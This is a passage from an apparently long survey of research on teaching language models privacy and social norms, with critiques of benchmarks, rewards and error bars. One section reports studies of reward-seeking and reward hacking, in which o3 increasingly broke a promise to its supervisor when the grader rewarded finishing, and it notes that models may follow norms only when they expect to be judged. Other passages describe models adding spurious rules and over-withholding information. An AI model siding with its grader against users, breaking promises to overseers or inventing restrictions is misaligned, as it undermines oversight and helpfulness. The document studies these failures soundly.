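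GPT-5.6 Sol is probably better at inferring rules than any of the three editors, but the difference in penalties may matter as much. A red cross appears after a single step, so it identifies the step that broke the norm, whereas "no response" applies to a message of perhaps a hundred words, any of which might be at fault. The members of the debate also never break the norm, so the newcomer can't learn from their mistakes.

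The choice of norms also favours the model. Li and colleagues retested the norms on which the model had succeeded, which made sense because they wanted to know whether those successes came from imitation. But these were also the norms for which the evidence was clearest to the model. The result does not extend to norms the model had only partly learned, where a distracting habit would be more likely to mislead it.

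The tests also measure different things. In the grid world, a newcomer that copied the pauses would take longer but could still finish without a violation. The score therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol rarely broke the norm, but not whether it copied the pauses. The lengths of its routes would show whether it paused.

Strong models invent rules even when nobody plants a habit. Li and colleagues split each model's final statement of the norm into separate rules. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43% were spurious, meaning the norm neither contained nor implied them. For one queueing norm, the model described the queue correctly but added a prescribed exit route and areas to keep clear.

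The experiments make it unsafe to assume that a model can tell norms from habits, though some current models may be able to. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, with the same habits and the same count of copied features, would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

### Following the norm or following the grader

A model can also follow a norm because it expects a grader to reward doing so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A reward-seeking model represents whatever scores it and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require such beliefs.

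As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one. Højmark and colleagues therefore create a conflict. They write thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer the opposite. They train one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

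gap = rate(f when the grader wants f and users don't) − rate(f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

where f is a feature such as double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. In early trials with documents about a single party, the researchers could not tell models trained to please different parties apart.

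The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 programming tests grew during training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

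The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
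|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. For a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a version of Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to cheat as readily, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

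These results raise concerns about rewarding norm compliance, because those rewards also come from a grader. A model trained against an LLM judge could learn to cite norms when it expects to be judged and ignore them otherwise. More varied training cases might not prevent this. They can expose a model that relies on a simple proxy, such as staying silent, but a model that correctly predicts what the judge will reward scores well on every case.

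The study does not show that training on norms has this effect. Its evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main programming tests. Franchi and colleagues probably trained their model for far less time, and nobody has measured whether it acts on beliefs about its judge. A flat reward curve would not rule this out, since a model may start acting on such beliefs without earning more reward.

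### A test for a norm-trained model

A developer could likewise reverse only the sanctions, using two versions of a set of messages between patients' assistants and a clinic. In nearly all the messages in both versions, the assistants leave out insurance details and begin with a reference number. In one version, the clinic sends back the few messages that include insurance details and accepts those without a number. In the other, it sends back the messages without a number and accepts those with insurance details. Each behaviour is equally common in both versions.

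The trained model reads one version and then writes a message for a patient who wants to know what an appointment will cost. The insurance details would help this patient, so copying the habit of omitting them makes the message less helpful. The developer compares how often the model omits them after reading each version. The figures below are invented to show how the results would look.

| Type of model | Omits the details when the clinic enforces this | Omits them when it is only a habit | Difference |
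|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from sanctions | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| Copies common behaviour | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Withholds everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model that withholds everything has the best score in the first column, but the difference shows that it treats both versions alike. Subtracting also removes most of the effect of accidental matches and word limits, because these affect both versions.

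The developer should run the test before and after norm training, because only an increase in the difference would suggest that training had helped. Some of the behaviours should be arbitrary, like the reference number, because the model's original training may already affect how it treats insurance details. The developer could also show the model a message that skips the habit and ask whether the sender did anything wrong. If the model answers yes, it has mistaken the habit for a norm, as the children did with the puppet. If it answers no but still copies the habit, it can tell habits from norms but doesn't apply that distinction in its own behaviour.

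To test a model trained on novels, the developer could rewrite a passage so that the neighbours shun a family for visiting too early but accept an elopement. If the model still reports a norm against elopement, it is probably relying on what it remembers about such novels instead of the neighbours' reactions in the passage.

Checking for reward-seeking takes more work because it requires training two further copies of the model on documents about its judge. A large gap between the copies' behaviour would be a clear warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret. If the training failed to instil the intended belief in a new model, the result would look the same as if the model were not reward-seeking. Such a failure is plausible, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

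## Identifying which context, and so which norm, applies

A model can know a norm and still apply it in the wrong setting. Suppose an assistant knows that Alex has depression. It should mention the diagnosis in a message to Alex's new doctor, who needs it to choose a treatment, but leave it out of a message to Alex's employer about a day off. Even if the assistant knows the norms of both medicine and employment, it still has to work out which ones apply to the message it is writing.

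A model has to recognise the context from the cues in the request, find the norm that holds in that context, and apply the norm to the case. Most tests cover only one or two of these steps, and models are much better at some steps than at others.

### Scoring the context

Franchi and colleagues reward their model for recognising the context. For each information flow it reports, the model names a social setting, such as "courtship" or "legal". A program converts this label into an embedding and compares it with the context labels of the norms from the same novel:

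R_context = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j cos(c_i, l_j)

Here n is the number of flows in the answer, c_i is the embedding of the model's label for flow i, and l_j is the embedding of the book's j-th label. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Each flow gets the similarity between its label and the closest label anywhere in the book.

This test is lenient because the score penalises a context only if it is foreign to the book, even when it is wrong for the passage. A model that labels a quarrel over a debt "courtship" can get full marks on *Pride and Prejudice*, because the novel has norms about courtship. A model could also write "interpersonal ethics" every time, because that is the most common context in most of the ten novels and covers 29% of the norms even in *1984*. The extractor recorded a context for every flow it found,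 so the program could have compared the model's label with that one.

The average score stayed near 0.12 during training, even though the test is lenient. Franchi and colleagues suggest that identifying the context is the hardest sub-task for the model. Another possible reason for the low score is that the model reported no information flow in 80–85% of its answers, and those answers name no context. If they score zero on this component, a model that reports flows in 20% of its answers, with an average similarity of 0.6, would score 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12. A rate of 15% and a similarity of 0.8 would give the same result.

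Neither the paper nor the study's code repository, pendulating's *Trawler*, specifies what reward "none" answers receive for context. The repository describes the context component only as a cosine similarity with a weight of 0.20.

The other reward curves provide some indirect evidence. Clarity and completeness were close to 1 after SFT but settled between 0.5 and 0.65 during reinforcement learning. Averages that include the "none" answers would be near the bottom of that range. For example, if half of all answers are correct "none" answers scoring 0.6, 30% are false ones scoring 0.1 and the remaining 20% are full records scoring 1, the average is 0.53. If the context curve also includes the "none" answers, their average context score can't be above 0.15, since they make up at least 80% of all answers. The consistency curve is evidence against this reading because it is too high to include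 the "none" answers.

A true average similarity of 0.12 would also be surprising. The model learned its context labels by imitating the extractor, which also labelled the norms, so the two sets of labels should use similar words. Zeros for "none" answers seem a more likely cause of the low score than the difficulty of the task, though this is not certain. Averaging only the answers that report a flow would show which explanation is right.

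If zeros are the cause, the component mostly rewards the model for reporting any flow at all. When only one answer in a pair reports a flow, that answer gains 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 of total reward, even if the passage contains no flow and the model invented one.

### What the context reward changed

When Franchi and colleagues added this component to the three format components, PrivacyLens leakage fell from 27.4% to 26.7%, but the HIPAA compliance score also fell, from 77.1 to 75.3. Their explanation is that PrivacyLens covers many settings, so a model benefits from matching each case to its context, whereas the compliance test requires rigid reasoning within one narrow legal framework.

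The explanation is reasonable, but the differences may be too small to need one. They amount to about three PrivacyLens cases and two court cases. Adding the coherence reward, which is unrelated to context, then reversed both changes and changed leakage by twice as much as the context reward had. Franchi and colleagues also report two sets of results for the full reward, with leakage of 26.7% in one and 27.1% in the other. That 0.4-point gap is more than half the size of the context reward's apparent benefit.

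The score for deciding whether HIPAA applies to a case is more informative, because that decision is itself a test of context identification. It was 93.9 both with and without the context reward, and 95.3 before any training, so there was little room for improvement. The model's weakness is in the next step, judging compliance. Court cases about medical records contain plenty of clues that they are about medicine, and a reward for naming the context can't help much when the model already recognises it. The reward also made no difference on the photographs in VLM-GeoPrivacy, where accuracy stayed at 59.9% even though there was more room to improve.

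### Inferring a norm that nobody states

Many norms are harder to find than a federal law. A clinic's receptionists may have their own expectations about who should hear what at the front desk, and a new assistant could learn them only from how people behave and react. Li and colleagues measured the ability to learn norms this way in NormGym, the grid world where a red cross marks any agent that breaks the hidden norm.

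Its 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from its original training. They come in four families. Access norms limit where agents may go, procedure norms limit how or when they may move, coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who may use which seats, doors or areas. In each run, the newcomer spends 200 steps in a café among six to ten agents and can revise its written guess at the norm after every step. It then carries its final guess into six new test runs, three in the café and three in another setting such as a bank or library.

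Joint success means the newcomer completes both its goals without breaking the norm. Li and colleagues placed entrances and goals so that the shortest route always breaks the norm and a newcomer can't succeed by luck or by ignoring it. The table gives the percentage of successful runs in the café.

| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 |
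| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 |
| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 |
| All 50 norms | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 56% of runs when it had to infer the norm and in only 9.3% when it was told, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. The gap was widest for queues, where it followed the rule in nine out of ten runs when told it but in only a fifth when it had to infer it. Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals but often broke the norm in doing so. Both models scored only three or four points lower in a new setting, which suggests that what they did learn wasn't tied to the café's layout.

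People can solve these tasks, though the results don't show how easily. Fifty participants each tried two norms, drawn from 25 of the 50, and reached 88% when only the best performance on each norm was counted. Li and colleagues used the best performances because they only wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. An average participant might have done no better than Claude Opus 5.

In NormGym, finding the norm is harder than following it. The HIPAA results show the opposite, with a score of 93.9 for recognising that the law applies and about 75 for judging compliance. These findings are compatible because the rules differ. A rule such as "leave by the left door" takes effort to discover but almost none to apply. With HIPAA, it is easy to tell that a hospital case involves medical privacy, but the statute's exceptions and cross-references are hard to apply. An assistant at a clinic would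 face both problems, because the clinic has unwritten customs as well as legal duties.

### Learning from other people's behaviour

Li and colleagues also examined what led models to revise their understanding of a norm. After each step, a separate model rated the accuracy of the newcomer's statement of the norm. Accuracy improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must stay away from members of other groups. It kept this inference for 56 steps, although other agents made 173 moves in that time that broke the supposed rule and were not penalised. It revised the inference only when it was penalised itself.

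Learning only from its own violations would be a serious weakness in a privacy assistant, because the assistant would have to reveal somebody's diagnosis before it could learn not to. A new receptionist can learn the same norm by watching a colleague get into trouble for mentioning a diagnosis.

Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. By their description, the newcomer reads about its own penalties in words but sees other agents' penalties as crosses in the picture of the scene. Its memory holds the last ten steps, and each entry records whether the newcomer was penalised but not whether anyone else was. The model therefore never saw all 173 moves at once, and it had more lasting evidence about its own mistakes than about other agents'. Researchers could list everyone's penalties in the memory to see how much of the difference remains.

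Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with a reinforcement learning method closely related to GRPO. They trained on 33 norms and tested on the other 17, always within the same family, so a model trained on some queue shapes had to infer others. They compared four training tasks:

| Training task | Joint success | Goals completed |
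|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Pick the norm from a list, given a history of events | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Judge whether another agent's action breaks the norm | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Choose actions and judge other agents' actions | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The 13.7% figure is seven successful runs out of 51, from three test runs for each of 17 norms, and the next best result is two successful runs. The combined task did better than learning to act alone even though the two completed about the same share of goals, so its advantage isn't just better navigation. The gain is still small and comes from few runs. After training, the model's statements of the norm still barely changed when it observed other agents, which means it hadn't acquired the ability the training was supposed to teach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one small base model, and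 a larger one might respond better.

The result also matters for training on novels, because a model could learn thousands of norms from ten books without getting better at inferring an eleventh society's norms from its members' behaviour. The benchmarks that Franchi and colleagues use would not reveal this, because none tests whether a model can infer an unfamiliar norm from how people react.

### Cultural cues at three levels of detail

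An assistant will often know something about the context, such as which country a user may live in, without knowing the norm. In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested how much detail models need to judge etiquette correctly. They had GPT-4 write 2,633 short situations about customs from 75 countries, using the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand at dinner in a friend's home. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "neutral" to whether this was acceptable.

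The answer depends on information outside the story. At the least detailed level, the model is given only the country, in this case India. At the next level, it is also given a general value, such as respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene. At the most detailed level, it is given the rule itself, to avoid eating with the left hand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level.

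| | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55 | 63 | 69 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 | 59 | 82 |
| People | – | 92 | 96 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. The differences between the columns are more useful, and they resemble NormGym's results with current models. GPT-4 could usually apply the rule when given it, but often couldn't identify the rule when told only the country. GPT-4 also wrote the situations, which may have inflated its scores.

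The comparison with people also needs care, because the students did well with norms they had grown up with, whereas the models had to cover all 75 countries. For the middle column, graduate students from India, China and South Korea each judged 12 situations from their own country. Rao and colleagues didn't test people by giving them only the country, since few people know the etiquette of so many places.

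The "neutral" situations are the most relevant to identifying context, because in these the character neither follows nor breaks the norm. For instance, the norm might concern compliments about food, while the story is about a guest who shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly. Even when given the norm, the five best models got only 42% of these situations right on average, compared with 94% of those where the character followed the norm and 85% of those where the character broke it. Some of the errors are understandable, because sharing lunch is acceptable by ordinary standards and "yes" is a sensible answer to the question as worded. But people who were given the same norms answered 98% of the neutral cases correctly. The models apparently tended to treat any norm in the prompt as applicable.

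That tendency could affect systems that retrieve norms and show them to a model, as some of the legal methods do. If the search returns a clause about psychotherapy notes for a question about an appointment time, the model has to recognise that the clause is irrelevant. Tests of these systems should include cases where none of the retrieved norms applies.

### What models represent internally

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model missed the context or noticed it and failed to act on it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) examines four models with seven or eight billion parameters using probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a property from the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in those numbers, though the model may not use it.

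Wang and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of practices that differ in who receives the information and on what terms (the transmission principle). In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a specialist to plan treatment or with friends at a dinner party to make conversation. Probes separated the appropriate practices from the inappropriate ones almost perfectly. They then trained separate probes for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle. Each probe could identify the five values of its own parameter but scored 20%, the chance level, on the other two. They conclude that models represent these three parameters independently.

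Yet the same models leaked private information. Llama-3.1-8B revealed it in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios, so if only the other half can count as leaks, the model leaked in 85 of 100 cases. Wang and colleagues use the term "privacy awareness gap" for the difference between what the probes find and what the models do. This gap fits the PrivacyLens results, in which models object to a disclosure when questioned and then make it.

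The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of awareness than they seem because the examples come from templates. A probe could separate "consulting specialist" from "dinner party" by detecting those words. The recipient in the second experiment is always one of five phrases, such as "an employer" or "a journalist". Telling these phrases apart shows that the model encodes the recipient, which is necessary for finding the right norm, but doesn't show that it encodes the norm itself. Better evidence comes from a probe that Wang and colleagues trained only on their templates and then tested on ConfAIde, whose scenarios other researchers wrote. It ranked an appropriate flow above an inappropriate one up to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

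None of the probes targeted the context itself. A model might represent "employer" and "diagnosis" separately without representing that the conversation takes place in an employment context rather than a medical one. Wang and colleagues could test this by describing the same recipient in two roles, such as a doctor treating Alex and the same doctor chatting at a party, and checking whether a probe can detect which role applies when the wording doesn't directly indicate it.

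They also tried to close the gap by steering, which means shifting the model's internal state as it writes, along the directions their probing had identified. On ConfAIde, steering along all three parameters together cut Llama-3.1-8B's leakage from 24.1% to 2.6%, while steering along any one of them alone raised it to between 53% and 63%. This suggests the model needs the parameters in combination, as contextual integrity would predict. But with the same setting, Llama-2's leakage rose from 23.7% to 27.4%. Steering in three directions at once also changes the model's state more than steering in one, and Wang and colleagues found that it can make answers worse in general.

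### Situations that belong to more than one context

Each of the examples so far has one context, but two contexts overlap in one of the role-play scenarios from Wang and colleagues. Alex has told Cameron about an eating disorder and asked Cameron to keep it private. At a team lunch, their colleague Kendall asks whether Alex is all right. The conversation takes place at work, but the norm that matters comes from Alex having confided in Cameron as a friend. A model could correctly label the setting "workplace" and still choose the wrong norm.

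A correct context label can also be too broad. Franchi et al. examined a PrivacyLens case in which a colleague asks a human resources manager about someone's pending promotion. The model revealed the person's performance evaluations and proposed pay rise, before training and after each stage. The manager, the colleague and the files all belong to one workplace, so naming the context doesn't separate what the manager may use in personnel decisions from what they may tell a colleague. The model would have to identify the manager's role as keeper of confidential records.

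In other cases the norms are unclear. Among the information flows from the novels, those in commerce had the highest share of "ambiguous" judgements, which Franchi and colleagues attribute to negotiations where the right answer depends on the terms. *From Black and White to Gray*, a blog post by developers of ConfAIde, argues that contextual privacy often has no single correct answer because incompatible views can all be valid. If so, a reward that accepts only one answer will teach the model to be certain in cases where people are unsure. A reward could instead give credit for naming both contexts and asking the user which applies, but none of the privacy rewards described so far gives credit for asking.

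Making the model more cautious doesn't solve the problem of overlapping contexts. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) put simulated participants under social pressure in scenarios where the same disclosure is right in one context and wrong in another. The researchers varied how the participants made decisions, their cognitive profiles and the models behind them. In every variant, better protection meant less sharing where sharing was appropriate. They suggest that the remedy may lie outside the individual model, for instance in explicit institutional policies. For Cameron, such a policy could direct questions about a colleague's health to that colleague.

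Another approach is to reward the model for finding the cues that reveal the context. In *CLUE*, Wu, Wu and Goldwasser (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to interpret conversations in which an earlier exchange changes the meaning of a later one. In their example, a speaker reacts to news of an extravagant gift with an exclamation that could express anger, but the same speaker used it playfully earlier in the conversation, so surprise is the better reading. The model must quote the lines that support each step of its reasoning. A program checks that the quotations are real, and an LLM judge decides whether each step adds a new, relevant inference that the quotations support. Repeating an inference earns nothing, and long-winded reasoning reduces the reward. Wu and colleagues also set the weights so that a fully correct answer always earns more than one that is not fully correct, however well the model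 quotes its evidence.

Training with rewards for both correct answers and evidence raised the average F1 score from 55.4 to 62.5 across eight tasks, including recognising emotions and norm violations. Rewarding correct answers alone, from the same starting point, raised it to 60.6, so the reward for evidence added about two points. It added almost nothing on norm violations, because rewarding correct answers alone had already brought the score there to 98.0. None of the tasks involves privacy or asks the model to name a context, so the benefit for an assistant is untested.

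The method would still fix a weakness in the context score used for the novels. A model could no longer earn credit for a label that occurs somewhere else in the book, because it would have to quote the words that place the passage in that context. In the team lunch example, it could quote Alex's request for privacy as evidence that Cameron is still bound by a friend's confidence. It could also quote Kendall's concern for a colleague as evidence that coworkers are expected to look after one another. Both inferences would be well supported, but the judge in *CLUE* has no instructions for deciding which norm should prevail.

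## Measuring whether the training worked

After SFT, Franchi and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, with GRPO and tested it on the five benchmarks again. In their abstract, they highlight the highest score for judging legal compliance and the strongest correlation with people's privacy expectations. Both gains over the SFT model are small, and on one benchmark the score fell to zero. The table shows the macro F1 scores and the correlation multiplied by 100.

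| Measure | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA applies (macro F1) | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Conduct complies with HIPAA (macro F1) | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| PrivacyLens questions answered correctly (%) | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| PrivacyLens adjusted leakage (%) | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| PrivacyLens helpful answers (%) | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| ConfAIde correlation with people's ratings | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| ConfAIde leakage (%) | 80.7 | 81.8 |
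| CI-RL vignettes completed (%) | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| Right level of detail on photographs (%) | 60.8 | 60.0 |

SFT produced most of the gain in correlation, raising it from 64.1 to 67.9, and GRPO added 0.3. On compliance, the final model scored 0.9 points higher than the next best model in the main comparison, Gemma-3-12B, which scored 74.4 without any privacy training.

### The zero on the vignettes

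A model completes a CI-RL vignette when its message contains every required keyword and no restricted one. A score of 0.0 means it completed none of the 729 cases. If its true success rate had fallen to 1%, it would have completed about seven.

A format failure is a more likely cause of the zero score than extra leaking or extra caution, because leakage and helpfulness on PrivacyLens hardly changed. Lan and colleagues' program requires tags that separate the message from the reasoning, and GRPO had rewarded the model only for structured records of passages from novels. The model may have returned a record or left out the tags. GPT-OSS-20B also scored 0.0 on the vignettes before and after SFT, although over 93% of its PrivacyLens answers were helpful. Both models would score zero if the program couldn't parse their output.

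SFT also trained the model to write records, but its vignette score rose by 2.9 points, which counts against this explanation. So if the format broke, it broke during reinforcement learning or because of some setting in that test run. The tests of simpler rewards leave out the vignettes, so they don't show whether the other GRPO models also scored zero.

If the program misread good messages, the zero is not a valid result. If the model has stopped following instructions about format, training has damaged that ability but not its grasp of privacy. Reading fifty of the outputs would probably show which happened. Franchi and colleagues describe the final model as "comparable or slightly lower" on most other benchmarks and don't discuss the zero.

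### Rival models on the same tests

Franchi and colleagues also tested two models already trained for privacy, the seven-billion-parameter CI-RL model from Lan and colleagues and Context Reasoner from Hu and colleagues. In the table, "helpful without a leak" is a share of all PrivacyLens cases, calculated from the published helpfulness and adjusted leakage rates.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Qwen3.5-9B, after GRPO | CI-RL | Context Reasoner |
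|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA applies | 95.3 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| Conduct complies | 72.4 | 75.3 | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| PrivacyLens questions | 95.1 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Helpful without a leak | 70.9 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 23.9 |
| ConfAIde correlation | 64.1 | 68.2 | 47.0 | 60.2 |
| ConfAIde leakage | 95.2 | 81.8 | 87.0 | 80.4 |
| Vignettes completed | 38.7 | 0.0 | – | 13.0 |

The model trained on novels beats both rivals on compliance by a wide margin, but so does the same model before that training. Most of the advantage therefore comes from starting with a newer and larger model. To compare the training methods, the researchers would have to run each rival's starting model on the same tests and compare the improvements.

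The rivals' scores also depend on who runs the test. Franchi and colleagues got different results from those the two teams published, and they suggest that LLM judges and different ways of reading the answers caused the differences.

### Which part of the reward produced the gain

In their abstract, Franchi and colleagues credit "GRPO with normative grounding" for the compliance result. Their tests of simpler rewards don't support this, because compliance was highest, at 77.4, without normative grounding. That model's reward compared its answers with the norms in the novels only on their context labels.

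It is also unclear which reward produced the main model. Franchi and colleagues say they trained it on the full reward with λ = 1, but its results differ from those they list elsewhere for that reward.

| Measure | Headline model | Format and context only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA applies | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Conduct complies | 75.3 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| PrivacyLens questions | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
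| Adjusted leakage | 26.7 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| Helpful answers | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Photographs | 60.0 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

The headline model matches the run without grounding on compliance and leakage. On the questions and the photographs it matches the full reward, though only by a tenth of a point. The caption to the main results labels the run "10% contrastive", but the method description applies contrastive scoring to every answer. The paper's submission history lists only the 21 April 2026 version, so no revision has explained the mismatch.

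The researchers may have copied some figures from the wrong run, in which case normative grounding did not contribute to the headline compliance score. Or they may have trained with the full reward twice, or tested the resulting model twice, which would mean that compliance scores can differ by 0.8 points even when the reward is the same.

Every GRPO version scored above the fine-tuned model on compliance, so reinforcement learning may have helped a little regardless of what it rewarded. To find out whether the norms contributed, the researchers could train a control model whose judge always receives norms from the wrong book. If the control scored as high, the content of the norms would not be the cause of the gain.

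A second control would fine-tune a model on ordinary fiction, which can apparently change how much a model discloses without teaching it when to disclose. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models that deal with an outside party on a user's behalf, for example to negotiate rent, and must not reveal things like the user's budget. They also fine-tuned a model on short stories with no norms attached. Its combined score for usefulness and secrecy rose, but its usefulness fell, so it may have leaked less only because its answers contained less.

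### How much a score can change by chance

A score would be different if the researchers had happened to collect other cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from all the questions it could have contained. For a score p on n questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 107 court cases and a score of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 107), or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 67% to 83%. The two-point rise from SFT to GRPO is less than half of one standard error.

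The compliance score is macro F1 rather than a simple percentage. It averages a score for the permitted cases with one for the prohibited cases, although only 20 of the 107 cases are prohibited. Franchi and colleagues don't publish the individual verdicts, but if their program could read every answer, only certain combinations of verdicts could produce each score. The table gives one of these combinations for each model.

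| Model | Compliance | Violations caught (of 20) | Permitted cases wrongly flagged (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 73.3 | 12 | 10 |
| Headline GRPO model | 75.3 | 13 | 10 |
| Format components only | 77.1 | 14 | 10 |
| With context and coherence | 77.4 | 13 | 8 |
| Full reward, λ = 1 | 76.1 | 14 | 11 |
| Full reward, λ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 12 | 9 |

Catching one more violation is enough to produce the whole two-point gain. Other combinations of counts also fit some of these scores, so this may not be what happened, but a two-point gain can be very weak evidence. With counts like these, the standard error of the macro F1 is about five points, slightly more than the simple formula gives.

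Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples. If a model catches 13 of 20 violations, the 95% Wilson interval for its catch rate runs from 43% to 82%.

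The correlation with people's ratings is just as uncertain. A correlation r over n items has a standard error of roughly (1 − r²) / √(n − 1). Even if all 108 ConfAIde questions were used to calculate the correlation, its standard error would be about five points, and GRPO raised the correlation by 0.3 points. PrivacyLens has more cases, but the fall in adjusted leakage from 27.4% to 26.7% is still only about four fewer leaks, 128 instead of 132.

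### What a paired comparison adds

These standard errors treat each model's score separately, although both models judged the same cases. If a case is hard for one version of a model, it is usually hard for the next version too. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences:

SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B) / n)

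Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a question. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 100 of the 107 cases, and of the other seven, one model gets four right and the other gets three. The first model is ahead by one case, or 0.9 points of accuracy. The paired standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with about 5 if the scores are treated as unrelated.

At best, the new model is right in every case where the two models' verdicts differ. Five such cases could all go the same way by luck 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), and six 3% of the time. So even if it makes no new mistakes, the new model needs at least six extra correct verdicts to pass the usual 5% threshold, and a gain of one case can't pass it under any method.

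The researchers could draw 107 cases at random with replacement, compute both models' macro F1 on that draw, and record the difference. Repeating this several thousand times would show how much the difference varies. The procedure requires only the stored verdicts.

Some of the noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from the data noise caused by having a limited set of questions. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the models' results question by question reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

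Repeated answers do less to make a single score precise. If the model's chance of complying is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the cases, Miller's formulas imply that four answers per case would reduce the standard error for compliance from 4.2 points to 3.0. No number of repetitions would bring it below 2.4, because there are only 107 cases.

This makes the comparison of the two contrastive penalties look weaker. Compliance was 74.4 at λ = 0.5 and 76.1 at λ = 1, which Franchi and colleagues describe as a two-point increase. But a score of 76.1 is possible only with exactly 17 wrong verdicts, and 74.4 only with 15 to 17, again assuming that the program could read every answer. The model trained with the stronger penalty therefore gave no more correct verdicts than the other. It scored higher because it caught more violations, though it also wrongly flagged more permitted cases, and macro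 F1 gives more weight to the rarer class. Leakage was 28.2% at λ = 0.5 and 27.1% at λ = 1, a difference of about five cases.

These calculations don't cover variation between training runs. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained each of their models three times, and the standard deviation of the leakage score across runs was between 3.7 and 5.3 points. Their smallest model's leakage fell from 57.7% to 19.0% on average, so the improvement is clear despite the spread. Franchi and colleagues report one result per reward, and most of their results differ by less than two points.

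### When the judge is wrong

Adding more cases doesn't help if the judge makes systematic errors, because the benchmark then measures what the judge labels a leak. Franchi and colleagues checked 50 PrivacyLens cases by hand and found that the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, misjudged at least one of three answers in 40% of them. At least 20 of the 150 verdicts (13%) were therefore wrong, and possibly many more.

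This may be consistent with the 92% accuracy that Shao and colleagues found for their own judge, Mistral-7B, because that figure is for single pieces of information. Each message has about three, and one wrong verdict can change the label for the whole message. If the errors are independent, a judge that is right 92% of the time makes at least one error in 22% of messages with three pieces (1 − 0.92³). Adjusted leakage also depends on whether the message was helpful, and on that the same judge agreed only moderately with people (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

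If the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, researchers can correct for them. Let p be the true leakage rate, s the share of real leaks that the judge detects, and t the share of clean messages that it passes. The measured rate is then

m = s · p + (1 − t) · (1 − p)

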